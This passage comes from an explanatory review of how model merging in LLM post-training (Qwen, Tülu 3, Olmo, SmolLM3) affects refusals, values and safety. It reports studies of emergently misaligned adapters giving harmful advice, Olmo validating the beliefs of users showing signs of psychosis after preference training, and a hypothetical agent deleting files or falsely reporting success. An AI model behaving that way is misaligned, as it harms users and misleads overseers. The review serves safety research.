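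Surprisingly, AdamW's benchmark average never fell below that of the starting model. The alignment tax appears only in particular skills. For example, the share of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's answers that stayed in the right language fell from 75.0% to 71.7%. The main results therefore support the online optimizer more as a slightly better way to do preference training than as a cure for a large loss of skills. The evidence that it protects skills is stronger when β is very low. At β = 0.001, the 7-billion-weight model's MT-Bench score dropped to 6.25 with AdamW, below its starting score, but stayed above 6.9 with OnTIES.

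With IPO, a relative of DPO, both online versions lowered the benchmark average, from 58.1 to 57.0 for OnDARE and 57.3 for OnTIES. Lu and colleagues also tried merging only every 5 to 200 steps. As merging became less frequent, MT-Bench scores fell back towards AdamW's, but benchmark averages fell less. Frequent merging thus seems to have helped MT-Bench scores more than benchmark averages, even though the method was designed to prevent forgetting.

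It is also unclear how much the SFT push contributes. Lu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0001 down to 0.0000001 and report the best benchmark average at 0.0000005. One pass through 61,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 480 steps. Even with every entry kept, the pushes would add up to 480 × 0.0000005, or 0.024% of the SFT difference. That seems too small to matter much, unless training ran for far more than one pass. But α clearly had some effect, since large values made training unstable, and the worst setting cut the smallest model's benchmark average to 7.4.

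Better evidence comes from ChildTuning, which drops part of each update and adds no push, much as OnDARE does when α is zero. On Llama 3, ChildTuning beat AdamW's benchmark average by 0.2 points, and OnDARE beat it by 1.3. On the smallest model the gains were much closer, at 0.3 for ChildTuning and 0.5 for OnDARE.

None of these tests measures refusal, flattery or any other disposition directly.

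### What Qwen's reports disclose

The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) covers the optimizer in one sentence, which names it, cites Lu and colleagues and gives its purpose as reducing the alignment tax. Qwen's launch post for the models also names the optimizer and states its purpose. The technical report omits the optimizer's version, α and p. It describes two rounds of preference training, one on a fixed dataset and one on fresh answers ranked by a reward model, but doesn't specify whether the optimizer ran in both. For SFT, by contrast, it gives the number of examples (more than 500,000) and passes (two), the learning rates, the weight decay and the limit on gradient size.

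The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) shows that the team used the same optimizer for DPO on about 150,000 pairs, with one pass and a learning rate of 0.0000007. Like the Qwen2 report, it omits the version, α and p. Both reports date from 2024, so they don't establish whether Qwen still trains its models this way.

### Why the preference data would not be enough

Even if Qwen published every preference pair it used for Qwen2, training on them with a standard optimizer would not reproduce the model, because part of each step came from the SFT difference. Repeating the run would also require the SFT checkpoint, the version of the optimizer, α and p. Asking Qwen for the models it merged wouldn't help much either, because it never had two finished models and a mixing weight, and the only merged file is the trained model itself.

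The SFT difference is an ingredient in the sense used for other merges, unlike an ordinary optimizer setting. The learning rate is also needed to repeat a training run exactly, but it only scales what the examples teach. If the gradient and its running average are zero, Adam leaves the weights alone, while the online merging optimizer keeps moving them in the SFT direction. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights towards zero, also moves them regardless of the data, but it carries no information about how to answer people. The SFT difference has one number for every weight in the model and reflects everything SFT taught, which for Qwen2 included examples on safety and role-playing. If Qwen had changed those examples, online merging would have moved the weights differently, even with the same preference data and settings.

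Ordinary DPO also depends on the SFT model, because training starts from it and the loss compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. Anyone repeating a DPO run therefore needs the SFT checkpoint, with or without merging. But DPO makes this comparison only on the prompts in the preference data, while the merging term acts directly on the weights, whatever the prompts are. If SFT taught a model to refuse questions about medicine doses, the merging optimizer would push the weights further in a direction that includes this lesson, even if no preference pair mentioned medicine. With α as small as Lu and colleagues recommend, the effect on refusals could be negligible. Qwen hasn't published the settings or measurements needed to tell.

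### Does merging reliably prevent forgetting?

Benchmark averages can hide a good deal of forgetting, because a model that loses one fact and gains another keeps the same score. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) instead measured forgetting as the share of individual questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it, minus the share expected from lucky guesses. They estimate the lucky share as (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b), where k is the number of options per question, a is accuracy before and b is accuracy after. For a model that scores 60% both times on a four-option test, this comes to 5.3%.

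They then merged each of three specialised 7-billion-weight models with the model it came from. Two of these, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3, were reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5 Instruct. The table shows how many liberal-arts questions each version forgot relative to Qwen2.5 Instruct. Distance is the size of the weight difference as a percentage of the size of the starting weights.

| | Distance | Unmerged | Merged, 20% Instruct | Merged, 80% Instruct |
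|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker | 1.8% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| OpenThinker3 | about 20% | 9.8% | 35.0% | 28.8% |

Merging helped OpenThinker, though a model that is four-fifths Instruct will naturally retain most of Instruct's knowledge. Merging made OpenThinker3 about three times worse, and the merged model often repeated words or numbers without reaching an answer. After adjusting for lucky guesses, OpenThinker3 could answer 81.1% of the mathematics questions before merging. At the 20% setting, the merged model lost the ability to answer nearly two thirds of those, or 52.3% of all the mathematics questions. The third model, Qwen2.5 Coder, was much further from its base, at 87%. Its merged versions lost the ability to answer between 6.1% and 15.3% of all questions, depending on the method, the mixing weight and the comparison model.

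Harmon and colleagues suggest that distance explains the failures. This fits the earlier bound on merging damage, which grows with the square of the distance. OpenThinker3 moved about eleven times as far as OpenThinker, so the bound allows roughly 120 times the damage. Three models are too few to confirm this. These merges also combined only two checkpoints each, while earlier work often used eight or more.

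These experiments merged finished models and did not test the online optimizer, which makes its changes in tiny steps. The same study also includes the Qwen2.5 assistants, which allow a rough check on the optimizer. The 7-billion-weight version forgot 8.2% of questions relative to its pretrained model and newly answered 11.0% correctly. For Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 assistant, the figures were 10.8% and 11.4%. The difference in forgetting can't be attributed to the optimizer, because the two companies used different data and methods throughout post-training.

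## Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3: merging decisions in open pipelines

Meta, Google, Cohere and Qwen withheld details needed to reproduce their merges. A few developers publish their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished model, and their reports also cover merges they tried and rejected. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released both Tülu 3 and the Olmo models this way.

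### Tülu 3: single runs instead of soups

To make Tülu 3, Ai2 post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on prompts with checkable answers. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report in *Tülu 3* that they ran the supervised stage several times with different random seeds, built soups from these runs with the free merging tool MergeKit, and compared average test scores.

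| | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 42 (default) | 59.9 | 71.8 |
| Seed 123 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Seed 456 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| Seed 789 | 59.8 | – |
| Seed 1011 | 59.8 | – |
| Best soup | 60.2 (seeds 42 and 123) | 72.5 (seeds 123 and 456) |

The best model soup scored 0.1 points higher than the best single seed at the smaller size and 0.1 points lower at the larger. Lambert and colleagues judged the two approaches comparable and released the best single run at each size, seed 123 for the smaller model and seed 456 for the larger.

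The larger soup is more impressive than this suggests. It scored 72.5, while the two seeds it combined, the best and worst of the three, average 71.3, so averaging the weights recovered almost everything the weak seed had lost. But the comparison includes only the best soup at each size. Five seeds allow 26 equal-weight soups of two or more runs, and Lambert and colleagues don't say how many they tried or what mixing weights they used.

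The average covers twelve scores. Three come from tests of knowledge, two from reasoning, two from mathematics, two from coding, and two from following instructions and chatting. The twelfth is for safety, and is itself the average of six safety tests. (The twelve scores for the released SFT models average 60.1 and 72.6, the same as the winning seeds, so the seed comparison almost certainly used this list.)

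Safety thus counts for one twelfth of the result. A candidate that gained two points on each of six skills and lost ten on safety would raise its average by 0.17, more than the gap between the best soup and the best seed. Ai2's experiments show a milder version of this tradeoff. When the team removed a set of real user conversations from the smaller model's training data, its safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2 but its average fell from 60.1 to 58.9, so choosing by the average would mean rejecting the safer model.

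Lambert and colleagues don't break down the seed comparison by test, so readers can't tell whether seed 123 refuses more often than seed 42. They held back a second set of tests during development to check whether they had tuned the model too closely to the first set. The second set has no safety test, so it can't show whether the safety scores have this problem.

Datasets also don't record the choice of random seed. Someone who used the whole Tülu 3 dataset and all the other settings with the default seed would get a 70-billion-weight model that scores 71.8 instead of 72.6 and probably answers some borderline prompts differently. Ai2 solves this by publishing the seeds, but a developer that publishes only its data leaves the choice hidden, even if it never merges models.

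Picking a seed has a limited effect, though. If a disposition varies randomly between runs, the best of five runs lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three 0.85. If refusal rates on some test vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a developer who ran five seeds and kept the one that refuses most would raise the rate by about 2.3 points on average. Merging with a model trained on different data can change the refusal rate much more. Tülu 3's developer chose by an average that gives safety little weight, so the released model's refusal rate is close to a random draw from the rates of the runs.

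### Merges in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Ai2 did use merging for its own base models. After the main part of pretraining, it trains on a smaller, richer mix of data while the learning rate falls, a stage it calls midtraining. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, describes a test of soups at this stage. The team started from one pretrained model with 7 billion weights and tried six data mixes. For each mix, it trained three runs of 50 billion tokens, each with the data in a different order, then averaged their weights equally and compared the result with the best single run.

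The comparison used two collections of general benchmarks, a knowledge test, and 200 school mathematics problems. Across 24 comparisons on these four measures, the soup scored higher in 21, tied in two and lost in one. The team concludes that merging was consistently as good as any single run or better, but the one loss is large. On the fifth mix, the soup scored 43.0% in mathematics against 60.5% for the single run, or 35 fewer correct answers out of 200. Sampling error on that difference is only about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap could be a misprint, or averaging could have damaged one skill.

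If the damage was real, it's a useful warning, because the same soup did better on the other three measures and would have looked like a clear improvement if it hadn't been tested on mathematics problems. None of the four measures tests refusals or values, so a similar loss there would have gone unnoticed.

Ai2 went on to merge all three of the larger OLMo 2 base models. The 7-billion-weight model averages three runs that differ in data order. The 13- and 32-billion-weight models each average four runs. Three of these trained on 100 billion tokens, and the fourth trained on 300 billion tokens of a different mixture, with about twice the share of academic papers (19.4% against 9.5%) and less mathematics (10.8% against 17.5%). The team found that including the fourth run worked better than averaging only the other three. Like Llama 3's, these two merges therefore combine data mixtures as well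 as reducing noise, but Ai2 publishes the make-up of each mixture.

For the next generation, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe different decisions at different sizes and stages.

- **Midtraining, 7 billion weights:** early experiments didn't show the gains seen in the larger model, so Ai2 used a single run.
- **Midtraining, 32 billion weights:** Ai2 trained two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens and merged them.
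- **Long-context training, 32 billion weights:** this stage teaches the model to handle longer documents. Ai2 ran it once and averaged the last three checkpoints, from steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921.
- **Supervised fine-tuning, 32-billion-weight reasoning model:** Ai2 trained with four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours on "evaluation, merging, and checkpoint confirmation".

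The last item, from the report's account of computing time, suggests that Ai2 built soups from models trained with different learning rates, but it doesn't establish whether the released model is a soup.

Ettinger and colleagues also give scores for the separate midtraining runs of both generations, which makes it possible to see what averaging added.

| Base model | Maths, single runs | Maths, merged | Code, single runs | Code, merged |
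|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 40.4, 41.4, 40.8 | 41.7 | 10.4, 10.4, 10.1 | 10.4 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 51.6, 51.9, 51.5, 51.9 | 53.9 | 19.9, 20.0, 19.6, 19.2 | 20.5 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 66.8, 65.4 | 69.7 | 38.4, 39.3 | 39.7 |

In mathematics, merging added 0.3 points to the best run of the small model, and 2.0 and 2.9 points to the large ones. This fits the earlier observation that averaging helps large models more, although three merges are little evidence. The next stage, long-context training, had a bigger effect than the merge, with Olmo 3's mathematics score falling from 69.7 to 61.4.

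Ai2 says it releases all of its intermediate Olmo 3 checkpoints, which puts its merges close to the highest grade of disclosure. The runs merged in midtraining were not deliberately trained to differ in how they treat people, so merging them is unlikely to shift the model's values much. The supervised merge would be more interesting to test.

### How the values of Olmo 3 changed during post-training

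Public checkpoints also let researchers follow a model's dispositions from one training stage to the next. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study from MATS, a research-training programme in AI safety, did this for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The study defines a value as a general consideration, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, that affects a model's answers to subjective questions.

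The researchers used an existing test of 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other without naming them. Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model, had written 14 sample answers for every question, seven for each value, running from strong opposition (0) to strong support (6). A second model compared Olmo's answer with the samples and placed it on both scales. The value with the higher position won that question. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each value a strength s such that

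P(value i beats value j) = 1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

A value whose strength is 1 higher than another's wins about 73% of their contests. Each value appears in about 330 questions on average, enough for a fairly stable ranking.

They ran the test on five checkpoints: the base model and the versions saved after supervised training on reasoning examples, supervised training on ordinary assistant conversations, DPO, and reinforcement learning. The base model ranked safety-related values low, as expected of a text predictor that goes along with harmful requests. Values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" rose in supervised training, which included datasets meant to teach safe behaviour. They fell again in DPO, while values such as "luxury" and "goal orientation" rose. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers a program could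 check.

The study also found that after DPO, the model had begun to validate the beliefs of users who showed signs of psychosis. Ai2 had curated its preference data, so this was presumably unintended.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports a similar pattern in Ai2's previous generation of models. In all four sizes, the average safety score fell after DPO and again after reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-weight model scored 93.8 after supervised training, 91.9 after DPO and 85.9 after reinforcement learning. Since the pattern appears in different models and tests, it seems likely that preference training in Ai2's recipe weakens some of the safety that supervised training adds.

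A ranking of values can be misleading, because in this test the answers that most favour certain values are refusals. Among the 12 leading commercial models in the original test, many rankings correlated with a model's general tendency to refuse. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The MATS researchers therefore wrote a second version with questions that don't prompt refusals. Even there, safety-related values tended to be correlated, so the 265 rankings are far from independent of one another.

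The researchers tested three methods for predicting these changes from the training data. Each method turns a training example into a direction, using the model's internal activity, the gradient of the training loss or a separate model that represents the meaning of text. For DPO, the activity method takes the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer. The researchers averaged these directions over the dataset and measured how closely the average matched each value's own direction. They predicted that the values with the closest match would rise the most.

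The predictions generally beat chance. Methods based on internal activity did better for DPO, and those based on text representations did better for supervised training. But the researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive". In one public dataset of preferences about harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. Training instead made the model less safe, because it learned to imitate preferred answers that were less safe than what it would have written by itself.

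In another experiment, the researchers trained on part of Ai2's DPO data twice, once as published and once with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The swapped data made the model clearly safer, while the original data had a smaller and less predictable effect. Apparently, it was easier to reinforce the model's earlier training than to reverse it.

These results come from an easier case than merging. Every dataset is public, the base model came from a single midtraining run, and the study compares successive stages of training instead of mixtures. If the data only roughly predict the values here, they'll predict even less about a merged model whose mixing weights are unknown. Someone could test merging directly by mixing the study's supervised and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 in different proportions, running the values test on each mixture, and seeing whether safety-related values change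 steadily or suddenly.

### SmolLM3: a published recipe

Few developers publish the mixing weights for a merge after preference training, but Hugging Face did in *SmolLM3* (2025), its announcement of a 3-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face trained the model to answer either directly or after visible reasoning.

The merge repaired a drop in performance on long texts that appeared during post-training. After pretraining on about 11 trillion tokens, the team trained the model on another 100 billion tokens to handle longer texts. It then trained the model on 140 billion tokens of reasoning examples, followed by supervised fine-tuning and preference training with Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a variant of DPO. Scores improved for mathematics, coding, chat and other skills, but fell on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts. The team traced the loss mainly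 to the reasoning stage. The preference data also contained no examples longer than 24,000 tokens.

To recover the lost ability, the team

1. averaged the APO checkpoints into a soup, and
2. mixed the soup with a mid-training checkpoint that handled long texts well, with a share of 0.9 for the soup and 0.1 for the earlier checkpoint.

The result matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and Hugging Face released it as SmolLM3.

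A little algebra helps to see what this does to the rest of the model's behaviour:

θ_merged = 0.9·θ_soup + 0.1·θ_mid = θ_mid + 0.9·(θ_soup − θ_mid).

The merge keeps 90% of every weight change between the two checkpoints. It reverses a tenth of the changes that damaged long-context skills, but also a tenth of those that taught the model how to answer people during supervised and preference training. It is the same operation as the last step of WARP, the method Google cites for Gemma 2, with η = 0.9.

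If behaviour changed linearly with the weights, the effect on refusals would be small but not always negligible. For example, if the mid-training checkpoint refused a hypothetical prompt about 5% of the time (a refusal margin, in log-odds, of −3) and the soup refused it 55% of the time (+0.2), the merged model would have a margin of −3 + 0.9 × 3.2 = −0.12 and refuse 47% of the time. Little would change on most prompts, where the soup consistently refuses or consistently complies.

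SmolLM3's result is a reason to distrust the linear estimate, however. Reversing a tenth of the weight change recovered all the performance lost on RULER, though the soup may already have recovered some of it. A small share of an older checkpoint can evidently have a disproportionate effect. Refusals might be more fragile than a linear estimate suggests, or more robust, and only a test could show which.

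The announcement describes no such test. During supervised fine-tuning, Hugging Face tracked performance in mathematics, code, general reasoning, instruction following and languages other than English. It reports that weights of 0.9 and 0.1 performed best, which implies that it tried others, but the announcement doesn't list them or their scores.

To test how refusals change across the mix, outsiders would need the checkpoints that were merged. The announcement doesn't say how many APO checkpoints were in the soup or which mid-training checkpoint the team used. Hugging Face promised to share intermediate checkpoints, but it did so while discussing pretraining, so the promise doesn't clearly cover the preference-trained models. It did publish the mixing weights, which Meta, Google and Cohere don't.

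### Choosing a merge by benchmark

All of these developers used test scores to choose their merges or to decide against merging, and the details of the test can decide the outcome. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a search over merges of 2 to 16 late pretraining checkpoints, weighted equally or in favour of newer ones. The team ranked the candidates on four aggregate scores and averaged the ranks, because the scores have different scales. No merge was uniformly better than the checkpoint the team had already selected. NVIDIA tried longer averaging windows, of 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens, for *Nemotron 3 Super* and found no improvement over checkpoints trained with a falling learning rate.

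The method of averaging test results can affect which merge wins. Average ranks can affect close decisions because they ignore the size of the gap between candidates. A candidate that loses by 0.1 points drops as many places as one that loses by 5, if no other candidate lies between. Averaging raw scores preserves the gaps, but one test with a wide spread can dominate.

AI systems now make some of these decisions too. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave AI research agents a language model with 9 billion weights, training data, eight GPUs and a time limit, and asked them to improve the model. The agents could edit the training data and method and, in some tasks, the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The agents could also merge models, and several did.

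One agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had 24 hours to improve a model's ability to complete tasks on the command line. It trained one model on 9,000 demonstrations and a second on 16,000, then tried merging them. Peng and colleagues report its scores on 50 validation tasks.

| Candidate | Share of the first model | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First model, with an earlier harness | 1 | 10 |
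| Second model | 0 | 10 |
| Merge of the two | 0.25 | 12 |
| Merge of the two | 0.30 | 5 |
| First model and two checkpoints from the second run | 0.33 | 10 |

The agent kept the 0.25 merge. Noise is a simpler explanation for the scores than a model that lost more than half its ability when the mixing weight rose from 0.25 to 0.30, then regained most of it at 0.33. The last merge isn't exactly on the same line as the others, because it includes an earlier checkpoint of the second run, but it is close.

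If a model solves each of 50 tasks with probability 0.2, its expected score is 10, and chance alone produces a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2.8 tasks. A score of 12 is well within the normal range, and a score of 5 or lower happens about 5% of the time. If the 0.25 and 0.30 merges were equally good, a gap of seven or more tasks between them would appear in about one comparison in nine (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.11). This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If many are nearly impossible for both models, scores vary less by chance, and the gap is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference.

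The agent also picked the winner after seeing the scores. If three merges each solved 10 tasks on average, the best of them would score about 12 through luck alone. Distinguishing a true rate of 24% from one of 20%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, would take around 1,700 tasks for each model. Merging takes so little compute that a developer or an agent can try dozens of mixtures, and the more they try, the more luck raises the best score.

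Peng and colleagues provide further signs of noise. They ran each validation task once, at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a lot of randomness in the model's choice of words. In a separate software-repair test, another agent tested the same weights twice, the second time with extra instructions in the harness. The model solved 52 of 150 tasks both times, but only 37 of those were the same. Some of that turnover comes from the new instructions, so it doesn't measure chance alone, but it shows that an unchanged total can hide a large change in behaviour.

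High validation scores also didn't reliably lead to high scores on the hidden test. On the command-line task, the agent with the best validation score, 13 out of 50, scored 13.5% on the hidden test, while an agent with 12 out of 50 scored 22.4%. The DeepSeek agent's merge, also with 12, scored 13.5%. The untrained starting system scored 8.9%, and the same model after its human developers' post-training scored 20.2%.

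Even a test with thousands of tasks would measure only whether the model completed them, not whether it deleted files it had no reason to touch, agreed to a harmful request or told the user that a failed job had succeeded. The two models in the DeepSeek agent's merge learned from different sets of demonstrations, so they may well differ in such habits. The choice of 0.25 set the balance between the two models based on two extra completed tasks.

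When the candidates' scores differ by less than the noise, choosing by score is little more than choosing at random, but the choice still determines every behaviour that the test didn't measure. Refusals would be among the easier ones to check. A developer could run the same 1,000 prompts on every candidate before choosing, which is enough to estimate each one's refusal rate to within about three percentage points.

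## Merging a safe model with a misaligned one

The pipelines above merge models that came out of ordinary post-training, so their values probably differed only mildly. Two other studies merged well-behaved models with models that give harmful answers, and their main results seem to conflict. In a 2024 study, misalignment carried over from the source models to the merged model. In a September 2026 study, merging in an equal share of a harmless model removed almost all of the misalignment.

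### How misalignment spreads

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular methods for merging expert models and found that the merged models inherited misalignment along with the experts' skills.

Later papers sometimes overstate this result. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as showing that a merge can be highly misaligned even when every model in it is safe. The original claim is only that merging passes on misalignment that one of the models already has.

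A developer can make a model less safe to merge without training it on any harmful data. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant with 8 billion weights on school mathematics problems. Its share of harmful responses to DirectHarm, a set of prompts asking for harmful help, rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. A developer who wanted a maths specialist for a merge might not have checked for this increase.

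Hammoud and colleagues propose a remedy that works with data-aware merging methods, which search for the mixing weights that score best on a set of examples. If all the examples test mathematics, safety does not affect the score. The researchers therefore treat safety as one more skill for the merged model to have. They generate synthetic examples for both safety and the expert's subject, and include both in the score that the search maximises.

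An invented example shows how this changes the choice. A developer merges a safe assistant with an unsafe maths expert and scores four mixtures.

| Share of the maths expert | Maths score | Safe answers | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 95 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 88 | 74.0 |
| 0.6 | 66 | 70 | 68.0 |
| 0.8 | 68 | 45 | 56.5 |

A search that maximises the maths score alone gives the expert a share of 0.8. A search that maximises the average of the maths and safety scores gives it a share of 0.4, which lowers the maths score by eight points and raises the safety score by 43. But if the expert has a harmful behaviour that none of the safety examples cover, the search can't select against it.

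### Diluting emergent misalignment

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied merging with models that show emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow type of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, can begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. Researchers can therefore measure both the narrow harm the model learned from its training examples and the broad harm that appeared as a side effect.

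They used four public models, each stored as a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that holds a fine-tune separately from the frozen base model. One pair had learned bad medical advice and the other risky financial advice. Each pair consisted of one adapter for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and one for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To merge an adapter with a partner, they combined the two weight differences:

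ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)·ΔW_misaligned + λ·ΔW_partner,

so λ is the partner's share. In most experiments, they first rescaled the partner's difference, module by module, to the same size as the misaligned adapter's. Without this step, a mixing weight of 0.3 could mean a slight change with one partner and a drastic one with another.

The test for broad misalignment consists of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. The test for narrow harm sets the same questions in the adapter's field, for example by asking about boredom in a hospital instead of at home. A language model rated each answer, and coherent answers that scored below an alignment threshold counted as misaligned.

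Retention is the rate of misaligned answers after merging, divided by the rate before. If an adapter gives misaligned answers 30% of the time and the merged model does so 12% of the time, retention is 40%. For a merge of two misaligned adapters, Zhou and Rodolà divide by the weighted average of the two adapters' rates instead. The table shows retention of broad misalignment for each kind of merge partner, and the share of the misaligned adapter's weight change that the merge keeps.

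| Partner's share λ | Weight change kept | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

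When both adapters are misaligned, between 83% and 96% of the broad misalignment survives at every mixing weight, even though the two learned from different subjects. With a benign partner at an equal mix, it practically disappears. (For Llama, the paper's table has 1% at this point and its text 0%.)

The columns for benign and misaligned partners have different baselines, because the benign figures seem to be relative to the undiluted adapter. Dividing the benign figures by the share of the weight change kept makes the two comparable, since the benign partner's own rate is close to zero. On Qwen, the adjusted figure is 87% at λ = 0.1, nearly the same as the 89% with a misaligned partner, but it falls to 53% at 0.3 and 17% at 0.4. After this adjustment, a small share of either kind of partner weakened the misalignment on Qwen by a similar amount, and the kind of partner mattered only as its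 share grew.

### Does the noise derivation fit?

In the earlier derivation, averaging preserves shared changes in full and shrinks private ones. If broad misalignment is a shared part of the medical and financial adapters, retention should be near 100% at every λ. The observed mean is about 89% and doesn't fall as the mix becomes more even, which is a good fit for such a simple model.

All fourteen figures are below 100%, so part of the loss is probably real, although the figures for each base model share the same two baseline measurements, and an error in those would shift them all in the same direction. Some loss would be expected if the two adapters produced the misalignment through slightly different changes. The variation from one λ to the next is no bigger than chance would produce. Each cell rests on about 480 answers, so if the true rate were 30%, the standard error would be about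 7% of that rate.

When a misaligned adapter is merged with a benign one, the derivation correctly predicts the weights but not the behaviour. An equal mix keeps half of the misaligned adapter's weight change but only 1% of its misaligned answers. The straight line in log-odds used earlier to estimate refusal rates also fits poorly. When misaligned answers are fairly rare, that line implies that each additional tenth of the benign adapter multiplies the rate of misaligned answers by about the same factor. On Qwen, the factors for successive tenths were 0.78, 0.79, 0.60, 0.27 and 0.10. If the first factor had held throughout, an equal mix would have kept roughly a quarter of the misaligned answers, about twenty-five times the observed share.

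Tests of the component models work for estimating a merged model's behaviour when all of them share the disposition being tested, but if only one has it, the estimate can be badly wrong at the intermediate mixing weights many developers use.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they emphasise different results. The benign partner in the 2026 experiments gave no misaligned answers before merging, so a merge that keeps 37% of the other adapter's misalignment has spread it. Zhou and Rodolà found that dilution works at an equal mix, but their figures at λ = 0.1 to 0.3 fit the view that one misaligned model is enough to corrupt a merge.

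The rest may come from where the ingredients started. All the adapters in the 2026 study were attached to assistants that Alibaba or Meta had already trained to behave safely. The ingredients therefore had safety in common, and averaging diluted the misalignment, which only some of them had. When whole expert models are merged, some may never have had safety training, or may have lost its effects while learning their subject. Averaging then dilutes safety, because only some of the ingredients have it.

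Experiments that mix an assistant with its own base model support this explanation. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results for mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell and then settled at around the base models' level of 43–60%. The base models had not been trained to be harmful and only lacked what post-training had added.

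The same paper argues that merges with a base model add no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model, and a merge must be at least as safe as its base. As evidence, it reports that scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed nearly flat (60–62% for Qwen). But WMDP doesn't measure whether a model will help with harmful requests. A merged model that follows instructions much better than its base but refuses hardly more often would be more useful to someone with bad intentions. The argument also gives little reassurance to users who expect the merged model to be as safe as the assistant.

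The starting-point explanation is an inference from separate experiments. A direct test would attach the same misaligned adapter to a base model and to its assistant version, merge each with the same benign partner, and compare the curves.

### Narrow harm that outlasts the broad warning sign

The most worrying result is that broad misalignment fades faster than narrow harm. On the Qwen medical adapter, a benign partner with a share of 0.4 left 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the narrow medical harm. At a share of 0.1, the gap was only 8 points. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, Zhou and Rodolà found that narrow harm persisted significantly more than broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the reverse was never significant. Adding two more partners on Llama, one trained for mathematics and one for retrieving information, brought the count to 44 of 56, again with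 no significant reversals.

Suppose the medical adapter originally gave misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones (both rates are invented). After a merge with λ = 0.4, the rates would be 3% and 22%. A developer who accepted up to 5% on general questions would release the model, even though it would still give misaligned answers to more than one in five medical questions like those tested.

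In a comparison of merging rules, the dangerous range did not extend to an equal mix, where broad misalignment and narrow harm were both close to zero under every rule. The gap between the two harms also varied considerably between adapters. When merged with random weights that had a 0.25 share, the Qwen medical adapter kept 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow harm, but the Qwen financial adapter kept 87% and 88%.

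Random partners also show that the partner needn't teach the model anything good. They only added noise and shrank the misaligned change, which was enough to weaken the broad misalignment before the narrow harm. In a further experiment, Zhou and Rodolà took each adapter by itself, kept a random part of its weight changes and set the others to zero. With 60% kept, about 30% of the narrow harm survived on Qwen and 20% on Llama, but never more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. This suggests that the broad misalignment weakens first because the narrow behaviour is stored more redundantly, so losing any one part of it matters less.

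On Qwen, keeping only the largest quarter of the changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow harm, while keeping a random quarter preserved none of either. Broad misalignment therefore doesn't depend on many tiny changes, which merging would easily wipe out.

The choice of merging rule made a large difference. On Qwen, with a benign share of 0.2, a plain weighted sum kept 55% of the broad misalignment and 70% of the narrow harm. The more selective TIES rule kept 26% and 50%, even though researchers designed it to protect skills during a merge. This loss is useful to a developer who wants to remove a harm, but a problem for one who wants to keep a good disposition that only one of the merged models has.

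### Ten percent of a large change

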